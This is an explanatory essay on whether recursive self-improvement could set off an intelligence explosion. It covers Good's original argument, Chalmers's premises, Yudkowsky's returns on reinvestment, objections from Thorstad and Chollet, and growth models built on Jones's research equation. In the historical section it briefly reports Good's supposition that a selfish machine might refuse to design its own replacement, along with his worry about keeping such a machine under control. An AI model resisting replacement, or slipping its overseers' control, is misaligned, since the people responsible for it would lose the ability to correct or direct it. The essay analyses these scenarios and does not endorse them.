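# Could a self-improving AI rapidly improve all human knowledge and technology?

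## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, and advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, with or without human involvement. This idea usually comes with a larger claim that the resulting systems would go on to improve everything else people know how to do, from medicine to weapons, fast enough to mark a turning point in history.

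For decades, mainly a few mathematicians and science fiction writers discussed the idea. Now people at the centre of the AI industry do too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, co-wrote the Chan paper with others, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems. The paper calls the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary but asks governments to prepare for one anyway.

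### Good's machine

The worry that machines might outdo their makers is about as old as the electronic computer. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do". A year later the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described a machine that could assemble copies of itself and, because it could learn, make other machines better suited to their surroundings. A forum post, *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion*, treats this as close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. However, McCulloch does not describe the improvement speeding up in the quoted passage.

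Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, added the idea of an "explosion" set off by machines designing better machines. He described it in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in New York State in December 1958, which the company printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the text deals with the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and the explosion takes up two paragraphs at the end. Good argued that once someone had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could set it to work designing a better one. At this point, he wrote, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination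 of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also suspected that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it came near some critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because that work would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He thought it more likely than not that a really useful artificial brain would come within a century, and guessed that if it did, it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between 1972 and 1989.

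The most quoted version of the claim comes from Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good concludes that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

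Good's 1965 definition stipulates that the machine is better than people at everything, so it surpasses them at physics, medicine and military engineering before it has designed anything. In 1959 he had required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one, and in the same sentence he went on to the handing over of all science and technology without arguing for that step. The 1965 reasoning applies to a real AI system only if the system fits the definition, which excludes a program that excels at AI research but is mediocre at chemistry.

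The passage ends by calling the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because people would depend on the machine's own advice to stay in control of it. An article in Gizmodo points out that most quotations omit both this clause and the paper's opening sentence, which says that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. With both restored, Good sounds less like a simple enthusiast or alarmist. He half-jokingly valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

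Good (1962) had earlier supposed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

The name "recursive self-improvement" came later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it, and perhaps coining it, in work from 2001 onwards that extended Good's argument. The paper also defines "intelligence explosion" more strictly than Chan and colleagues do, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. A twentyfold speed-up that lasted a year and then died away would meet Chan and colleagues' definition but not this one, because capabilities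 would remain finite.

### The comparison with the bomb

Outside technical circles, people often make the argument by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. In his 2023 essay *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari recalled that after 1945 governments reshaped the international order to protect humanity from nuclear technology. He argued that AI needed an even quicker response because "nukes cannot invent more powerful nukes", whereas AI can make more powerful AI. He proposed that companies should have to pass safety checks before releasing powerful AI tools, much as drug companies do with medicines.

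Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, makes the same point. In GZERO Media's *The risks of reckless AI rollout with Tristan Harris*, he asks listeners to imagine a hammer that thinks about hammers at PhD level, invents better ones, copies itself and earns money. He says such a hammer is no longer a tool and has more in common with a new species. After Harris grants that AI systems are not yet doing their mathematics and materials science autonomously, his host, the political scientist Ian Bremmer, replies that a system that follows the incentives of the companies behind it is still, in that sense, a tool.

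Aza Raskin, another co-founder of the centre, turned the comparison into an account of a race. In 2026, in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, he argued that whoever first automates coding can automate the AI researcher, and that the automated researchers then produce better ones. The winner, in his account, gets a runaway lead and dominates hacking, weapons development and technology generally. By this stage the line about bombs had come to include the claims that AI improves itself, that the improvement accelerates, that the skill spreads to weapons, and that all of this happens before any rival can catch up.

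Harari has a second version that sounds similar but makes a different point. He told the IMF's magazine (2024) that an atom bomb could not decide whom to bomb, but AI can. This contrast is about who makes decisions, and it would hold even if AI never improved. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that AI can invent new medicines and also weapons "that go beyond our imagination". This claim is about the breadth of what AI can do, and it could also be true without self-improvement, as long as people kept improving AI themselves.

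The comparison identifies a real difference. People have designed every improvement in warheads, whereas an AI system can itself do design work. But many other technologies also help to improve themselves. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. Cunningham and colleagues remark that if recursive self-improvement just means a technology contributing to its own improvement, the term could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI might differ in how much of the work it would do. Chips speed up one part of a process that engineers direct, but an AI system might take over a growing share of the whole process, so that each advance speeds up more of the steps that lead to the next.

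### Models, training and compute

Good imagined a machine that designed another machine or added new equipment to itself. Today's argument is mostly about software, and following it requires a rough idea of how people make and run an AI model.

A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first gather an immense collection of text and other material and filter out duplicates and harmful content, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. In pre-training, the model predicts what follows a stretch of text, and a procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation a little more likely. This step is repeated an enormous number of times and uses most of the data and a great deal of computing. Some of the further training uses examples that people have written or labelled. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check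 an answer, the model can also make its own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. After training, the numbers normally stay fixed, and the developer runs the model to compute responses to questions or tasks.

Compute is the hardware and processing used to train, test and run an AI system. A common measure is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOPs in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. If eight billion people each did one operation a second without a break, they would need about 400 million years to match that.

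Training an AI model can take three months or more, but copying it afterward costs almost nothing. Its owner can run as many copies at once as the available chips allow, which is impossible with a human expert. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as present ones, a single leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

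Developers can get more out of AI in two broad ways, by improving hardware or by improving software. Hardware improvements provide more or better compute through faster chips, more chips and new data centres to hold them. Software improvements let developers do more with the compute they already have, through better algorithms, better training data, cleaner code or a better-run research programme. New hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction, while a developer can use a better model in the next round of research almost immediately. This is why Chan and colleagues concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone.

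Software gains can be large. Developers can measure them by algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute they need to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues use the text-prediction performance of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as their benchmark. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match it by a factor of 700, or roughly two and a half times a year. For that task, a developer with 2019's chips and 2026's methods could do as well as one with 700 times as many chips and 2019's methods.

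*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of software gain, in efficiency and in capability. Efficiency is the amount of research AI gets done per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, so raising it is like adding more automated researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. A laboratory could have a vast number of automated programmers and still have to wait for a person to decide which experiment is worth running.

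### Five steps

Taken whole, the claim that a self-improving AI would rapidly improve all human knowledge and technology has five parts.

1. AI can improve AI, by doing a substantial part of the research that produces its successors.
2. The gains compound: each improvement helps bring about the next, strongly enough that progress keeps speeding up.
3. The ability carries over, so that systems which are good at improving AI are also good at biology, engineering, weapons design and the rest.
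4. Those other fields then advance quickly in practice, in laboratories, factories and hospitals as well as on paper.
5. The result is a break in history, the kind of event for which the mathematician John von Neumann and later the novelist Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity".

Good covered most of this argument in a few sentences, but it has several steps, and each can fail even if the ones before it hold. The second step fails, for example, if one generation of AI makes its successor 50% better, that successor makes the next only 25% better, and the gain keeps halving. AI would keep improving AI forever but never become 2.4 times as good as it was at the start. If every generation managed 50%, the tenth successor would be nearly 58 times as good. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's "unquestionably" on these grounds. New ideas may become harder to find, or the loop may hit a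 bottleneck, a necessary step that does not speed up and so limits the whole process.

The third step can fail even if the second succeeds. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving AI itself, from broad ones, which are useful across science and the economy. Narrow capabilities might improve rapidly while broad ones barely improve. Chan and colleagues likewise allow that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general.

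Even an AI that outclassed people at everything might fall short at the fourth step. Chan and colleagues, who argue that the danger is serious, acknowledge this, noting that experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators have rules to enforce. Their example is a vaccine, which AI could help design quickly but people would still have to manufacture, distribute and give to each recipient.

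The last step depends partly on what one compares the outcome with. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could be the most consequential technological development in history. Cunningham and colleagues describe what would follow if the feedback were as strong as some expect, and they compare it to the Enlightenment, which would make it an immense change with a precedent.

The full claim requires every step to hold, so it is less certain than any single step. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones had held, would put the full claim at about one in three. That person could still expect AI to transform science. If the gains from self-improvement faded, human researchers with ever more compute might keep improving AI at a steadier pace, and the resulting systems could still change medicine or weaponry a great deal. Good's explosion would probably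 bring such changes faster.

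## What does the self-improvement argument assume?

For decades, few academic philosophers examined Good's argument. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to change that in *The Singularity* (2010), which rewrote the argument as numbered premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

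1. *Equivalence:* before long, there will be AI.
2. *Extension:* once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. *Amplification:* once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So, before too long, there will be AI++.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters", which I discuss below. The timing is loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. The argument would still succeed if AI++ took thirty years to develop from AI+, but that would be too slow to count as an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense.

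Chalmers defends the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people could eventually simulate, and that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should be able to as well. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument from evolution. Intelligence might be so hard to evolve that it appears on very few planets, and anyone who asks the question necessarily lives on one of them. In his reply to critics, also titled *The Singularity* (2012), Chalmers therefore relied mainly on simulation and only secondarily on evolution.

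Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but parents have no way of improving the process to produce geniuses. Brain simulation has the same limitation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Current AI comes from machine learning, so the premise is more plausible now than it was in 2010.

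Most of the difficulty is in the amplification premise. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its makers, intelligence increases more than 100-fold in 49 generations. For that to happen, the thesis must hold for dozens of generations in a row, though it need not hold forever.

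A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks showed how much the argument depends on this thesis. If a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including teaching teachers, then a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The wording is almost identical to Good's, yet nobody expects a teaching explosion. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Designing AI may differ from teaching in both respects, but Good's definition does not show that it does.

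Defeaters are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. They include wars and other disasters, resource shortages, legal bans, and unwillingness. AI+ systems might decline to build successors, as Good suspected a selfish machine would. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. He asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent AI+. They thought it would not, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

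Counting resource shortages as defeaters makes the conclusion easier to defend but less informative. "Absent defeaters, there will be AI++" could still be true if a lack of chips or electricity halted the process after two generations. Someone trying to predict what will happen also needs to know how likely such shortages are.

### When the gains shrink

If each improvement adds half as much intelligence as the one before, the total gain is limited. For example, if the first adds one unit, the second adds half a unit and the third adds a quarter. Each gain covers half the remaining distance to 2 units, so the total never passes 2.

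Chalmers calls this problem diminishing returns, and the AI researcher Drew McDermott raised it in a commentary on his article. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each machine in the chain as better than its maker by at least some fixed amount, so the gains cannot shrink toward zero. This definition makes the argument logically sound on that point, but leaves open whether such machines would keep appearing. Chalmers agreed that the proportionality thesis was the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it.

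Gains can also shrink without the total reaching a ceiling. If they go 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any number, though it takes 12,367 generations to pass 10. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the gains shrink and how long each generation takes. Suppose each generation of machines needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The first round takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many rounds would fit within four years. Because the time per round halves while the 10% gain stays the same, intelligence would grow without limit in those four years.

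Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinity, but thinks such a process might run until it reached physical limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* stresses that the infinite version is demanding because it requires the time each round of the loop takes (the generation time) to approach zero rapidly. Growth can be faster than exponential without meeting that condition.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

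In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats self-improvement as an investment problem. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it think better. Yudkowsky calls the resulting gains the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and asks whether they are large enough to keep the process going.

He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. It dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. If they had all emerged promptly, they would have doubled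 every tenth of a second with the same k.

A simple way to apply this to AI is to let k be the ratio of each gain to the one before, so the series 1, 1/2, 1/4 has a k of 1/2. For any k below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k) times the first gain, which gives 2 for a k of 1/2, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. Self-improvement can therefore produce a large total gain even if each gain is smaller than the last. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change AI's capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

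Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1 because each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing power. Millions of artificial copies of John von Neumann would then achieve little more than a single copy. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as in the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains at once, without waiting for new chip factories.

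Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that returns could be high. If each step up in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, our ancestors' later steps should have taken far longer than the earlier ones, but getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also argues from brain size. Natural selection enlarges an organ only while the benefits of extra tissue outweigh the burdens, and hominid brains kept growing for millions of years. He infers that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too. Humans later gained all the benefits of farming, science and computers without being able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI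 could make equivalent improvements to itself.

I think this is decent evidence that better minds were not prohibitively hard for evolution to find. It is much weaker evidence for the proportionality thesis. No hominid designed its children's brains, so the fossil record cannot show whether a more intelligent designer gets better results. Brains might also have kept growing because living in larger groups made cleverness more useful. Yudkowsky presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

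### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence. He argues against the strong claim that self-improvement will then make their general intelligence grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and that this will be a fundamental break in history.

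Thorstad begins by arguing that sustained accelerating growth is improbable and needs strong evidence, because very few things grow this way for long. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. That year has come, and the United Nations projection Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. I find this persuasive against confident forecasts of endless acceleration. But a claim that intelligence will grow only a thousandfold over twenty years needs much less evidence. Thorstad notes that doubling every two years would produce that gain, which is slower growth than most advocates of an explosion have in mind.

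Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He adds that using AI researchers does not help, because the difficulty lies in the remaining problems and not in who works on them. That is true, but more and better researchers can still make more discoveries. If AI research effort grows faster than the problems get harder, progress speeds up anyway, and the objection does not settle whether it will.

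Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If one-tenth of a process cannot speed up, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast, however fast the rest becomes. This rules out unlimited acceleration for as long as that tenth stays fixed. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit five years of progress into six months, which is an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition. The case for doubt would be much stronger if half the process could not speed up, since the whole process could then run at most twice as fast.

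Thorstad also points to physical constraints. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions. Any route to better AI will eventually meet limits like these. Chalmers agrees that limits exist but sees little reason to think human intelligence is close to them, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near them. Thorstad's argument requires the limits to slow progress early, and the state of chip manufacturing does not show that they would, especially if better software can get more out of the same chips.

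Thorstad's last general objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad can fairly answer that his opponents must then say which scale measures intelligence, and why a high score on it would bring the power they predict.

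Thorstad's most convincing criticism is of the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in results, and gave the example of Alan Turing, who helped create the computer when an average person would have created nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and cannot show what happens after dozens of rounds of improvement. Besides, many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example does not tie design ability to intelligence. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, which they would have to do for the chain to continue.

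Thorstad finds a similar gap in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines the rate of progress as the effort and skill that go into improving AI, divided by how strongly the problem resists improvement. To get an explosion, he supposes that the problem gets easier as the AI gets more capable, and he cites the regular doubling of computing power as a precedent. But chipmakers sustained that doubling by greatly increasing their research effort, so Thorstad argues that the history suggests a problem that gets harder.

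### Chollet's civilisation

François Chollet, who created a widely used software library for building neural networks, objected in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that a mind cannot become much more intelligent on its own. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute where he worked.

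Chollet argues that intelligence is always fitted to a body, an environment and a culture. He says a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a clever child who grew up in the jungle would not become a scientist. He also cites a "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that we do not face all possible problems, because the real world has patterns. A rule that always gives a coin a 73% chance of heads is good for one kind of coin, while a rule that learns from past tosses works for any biased coin. A person can also notice that a sequence repeats every three tosses. In a world with patterns, some minds are more general than others, and I think this is enough to answer the objection based on the theorem.

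Chollet's claim about civilisation is harder to answer. He says that no individual human could build an AI, but that billions of people, with their books, computers and institutions, do it together over a long time. He argues that future AIs would contribute to this work but could not do it alone. Yudkowsky's best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. He also notes that the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who were coordinating their moves online, which suggests that people do not combine their thinking very efficiently.

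AlphaGo Zero improved by playing Go against itself, and Go's fixed rules decided who won each game. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a system can improve on material it generates itself when something independent of the system decides what counts as success. In open-ended research, the standards for judging success may also need improving, and a system that sets its own standards can meet them by agreeing with itself even when it is wrong.

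Chollet also claims that human brains were never much of a bottleneck in designing AI. In response, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might speed up fiftyfold. He has no data for that figure, but it is hard to believe that progress would not speed up at all. When Chollet says that self-improving systems do not grow exponentially in practice, Yudkowsky offers world GDP as a counterexample. This refutes the general statement but gives little support to the idea that a lone AI could race ahead, because the world economy grew through the collective activity Chollet was describing.

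Chalmers had already replied to similar points about bodies and culture by saying that designers could give an AI a body and put it among other intelligent systems. Developers have since partly supplied the culture by training models on a vast amount of civilisation's writing. This weakens Chollet's picture of a brain in a jar, but the training does not give a model the laboratories, chip factories and suppliers that civilisation also provides.

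### One quantity or many?

So far the argument has treated intelligence as a quantity, like height, that a machine can have more or less of. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet complains that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and objected that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, in an article for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. Chalmers's published paper defines these terms by comparing machines with humans and mice, but it does not define intelligence itself.

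Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is not a single quantity. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they see no principled way to weigh those goals against each other. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while another, equally reasonable formula would give it a very different score. They expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others. Such a system might count as AI+ in mathematics before it counted as AI in some everyday task, so it would not pass through Chalmers's levels in order. If machines cannot be ranked on a single scale, there is also no single curve of intelligence that could rise sharply.

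Even for a single skill, whether there seems to be an explosion can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose each generation of a program makes half as many mistakes as the last. Its accuracy might go from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, with each gain half the size of the one before, and it could never exceed 100%. The same program's average number of problems per mistake would go from 2 to 4 to 8 and keep doubling. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other version of the same measure. He therefore limits it to measures that fit our ordinary idea of intelligence, but that idea is too vague for us to choose between accuracy and problems per mistake.

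His better answer is to make the argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. The argument then needs only two abilities. The first, which he calls G, must be such that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more again. The second, H, must be an ability people care about that rises when G rises enough. G might be skill at programming, and H might be skill at some kind of scientific reasoning. H can grow much more slowly than G. If a hundredfold increase in H required a thousandfold increase in G, and G grew by 10% each generation, the increase in H would take 73 generations.

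I think this answers the objection that intelligence is not one thing, but it leaves more to prove. Good's definition already covered physics, medicine and weapons. With G and H, somebody has to show that each ability follows from skill at building AI. Chalmers admits that this is an open question. He adds that the link can be indirect, because a system with great design skill might lack an ability itself and still be able to build another system that has it.

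### What "self" means

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. When a model writes code for training its successor, the successor is a different model, and people, other models and many chips also contribute.

A self-improvement loop exists if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, whether or not any program rewrites its own code. Chalmers's argument, for example, is about a chain of separate machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about today's research, where improvement can come from a combination of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers.

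According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement as expanding a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks. For example, a model that trained its successor to give better medical advice would not necessarily have made it better at AI research.

Where one draws the boundary matters for claims about autonomy. A laboratory that as a whole gets better at making AI is improving itself, but laboratories did this before AI did any of the work. Anyone who claims that the AI is improving itself has to say which steps people still do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the term "autonomous" for cases where AI systems do much of the work of proposing, testing and implementing improvements with little human direction. A step that still depends on people can limit the speed of the whole loop.

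### What only measurement can settle

Reasoning alone can show that the argument needs the proportionality thesis, but the relevant quantities have to be measured. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap, calls for studying how much each generation gains, how long it takes, what resources it uses and whether the gains carry over to other fields. It recommends studying these together because a large gain that took ten times as much compute is poor evidence that the loop can sustain itself, and a large gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one arrive sooner.

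The roadmap also warns that gains over a few generations do not show that acceleration will last. In one process, each gain might be 1% smaller than the last, and in another, 1% larger. After ten generations, their totals would be 9.6 and 10.5 times the first gain, a difference that a noisy benchmark could easily hide. Yet the first total would never exceed 100 times the first gain, while the second would grow without limit. To tell the two processes apart early, researchers would need to know what makes the gains grow or shrink.

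## When would self-improvement speed up, and when would it fade?

The gains from research grow or shrink depending on how much research is going on and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones combined both factors in one equation for technological progress in general, and several recent models of self-improving AI start from it.

### Jones's equation

Let A be the level of a technology. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues take A to be algorithmic efficiency, so it doubles when developers need half as much compute to train a model of a given ability. Let L be the number of researchers. Jones's equation is then:

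increase in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) stands for the productivity of a single researcher. The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage rate of growth:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Jones assumed λ is at most 1, because people working on the same problems at the same time repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 41%, since 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41.

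The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed staff could improve the technology by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 1.41, so the same staff takes 41% longer to achieve the next doubling. For any β above zero, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones argued that technology grew exponentially for so long because better technology also supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

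He later helped to measure the effect. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied a range of industries, products and firms, and found that ideas were getting harder to find in all of them. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. By the time they wrote, maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

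This supports Thorstad's objection that research problems get harder, but the 18-fold figure sounds worse than it is. Chip density doubled more than twenty times over the period, about once every two years, while the number of researchers doubled only a little over four times. Each doubling of researchers therefore went with about five doublings of density. This rough estimate attributes all the progress to researchers, although chipmakers were also spending increasing amounts on factories and equipment.

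The ratio in that sum is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* expresses r in terms of growth rates, so that if research inputs grow by 10% a year and r is 2, output grows by 20% a year. In Jones's equation r equals λ/β, because growth stays steady only if L^λ rises at the same rate as A^β, which requires A to double λ/β times for every doubling of L.

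### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If better algorithms make them cheaper to run as well as to train, the number of AI researchers is the available compute, C, multiplied by A. Putting L = C × A into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, only the last term changes over time. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β (r above 1) and slows down if λ is smaller (r below 1). This feedback was missing with human researchers, because increases in A didn't add anyone to the staff.

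Below, r means λ/β. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, instead uses r for the whole exponent of A in the original equation, which becomes 1 + λ − β after the substitution. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values can otherwise differ. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, for example, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

For an example, let β be 0.5 and let the first doubling of A take six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. Ten doublings make AI research 1,024 times as efficient, and the time they take depends heavily on λ:

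| Who does the research | r | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, λ = 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.3 months | 31 months |
| AI, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| AI, λ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 29 months | 148 months |
| A fixed human staff | no feedback | 136 months | 449 months |

In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 38 months. In the third row, progress slows throughout, and there is never an intelligence explosion, meaning years of progress in months. Even so, the AI workforce achieves a thousandfold gain in about 12 years, while the fixed human staff would need 37 years.

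The threshold matters less in the short run than these rows suggest. If λ is 0.55, r is 1.1 and A eventually goes to infinity, while if λ is 0.45, r is 0.9 and progress keeps slowing. But the first four doublings take 23 months in the first case and 25 in the second, so it would be hard to tell from early measurements which case we were in.

One assumption behind the threshold is that AI does all the work. While people still do some of it, a 1% rise in A adds less than 1% to total research effort, which weakens the feedback. Under the general condition that Cunningham and colleagues give, progress speeds up without more staff or compute only if r times that percentage increase in effort is above 1. If a 1% rise in A added only 0.5% to research effort, r would need to be above 2. Partial automation can therefore make research much faster without making it accelerate on its own.

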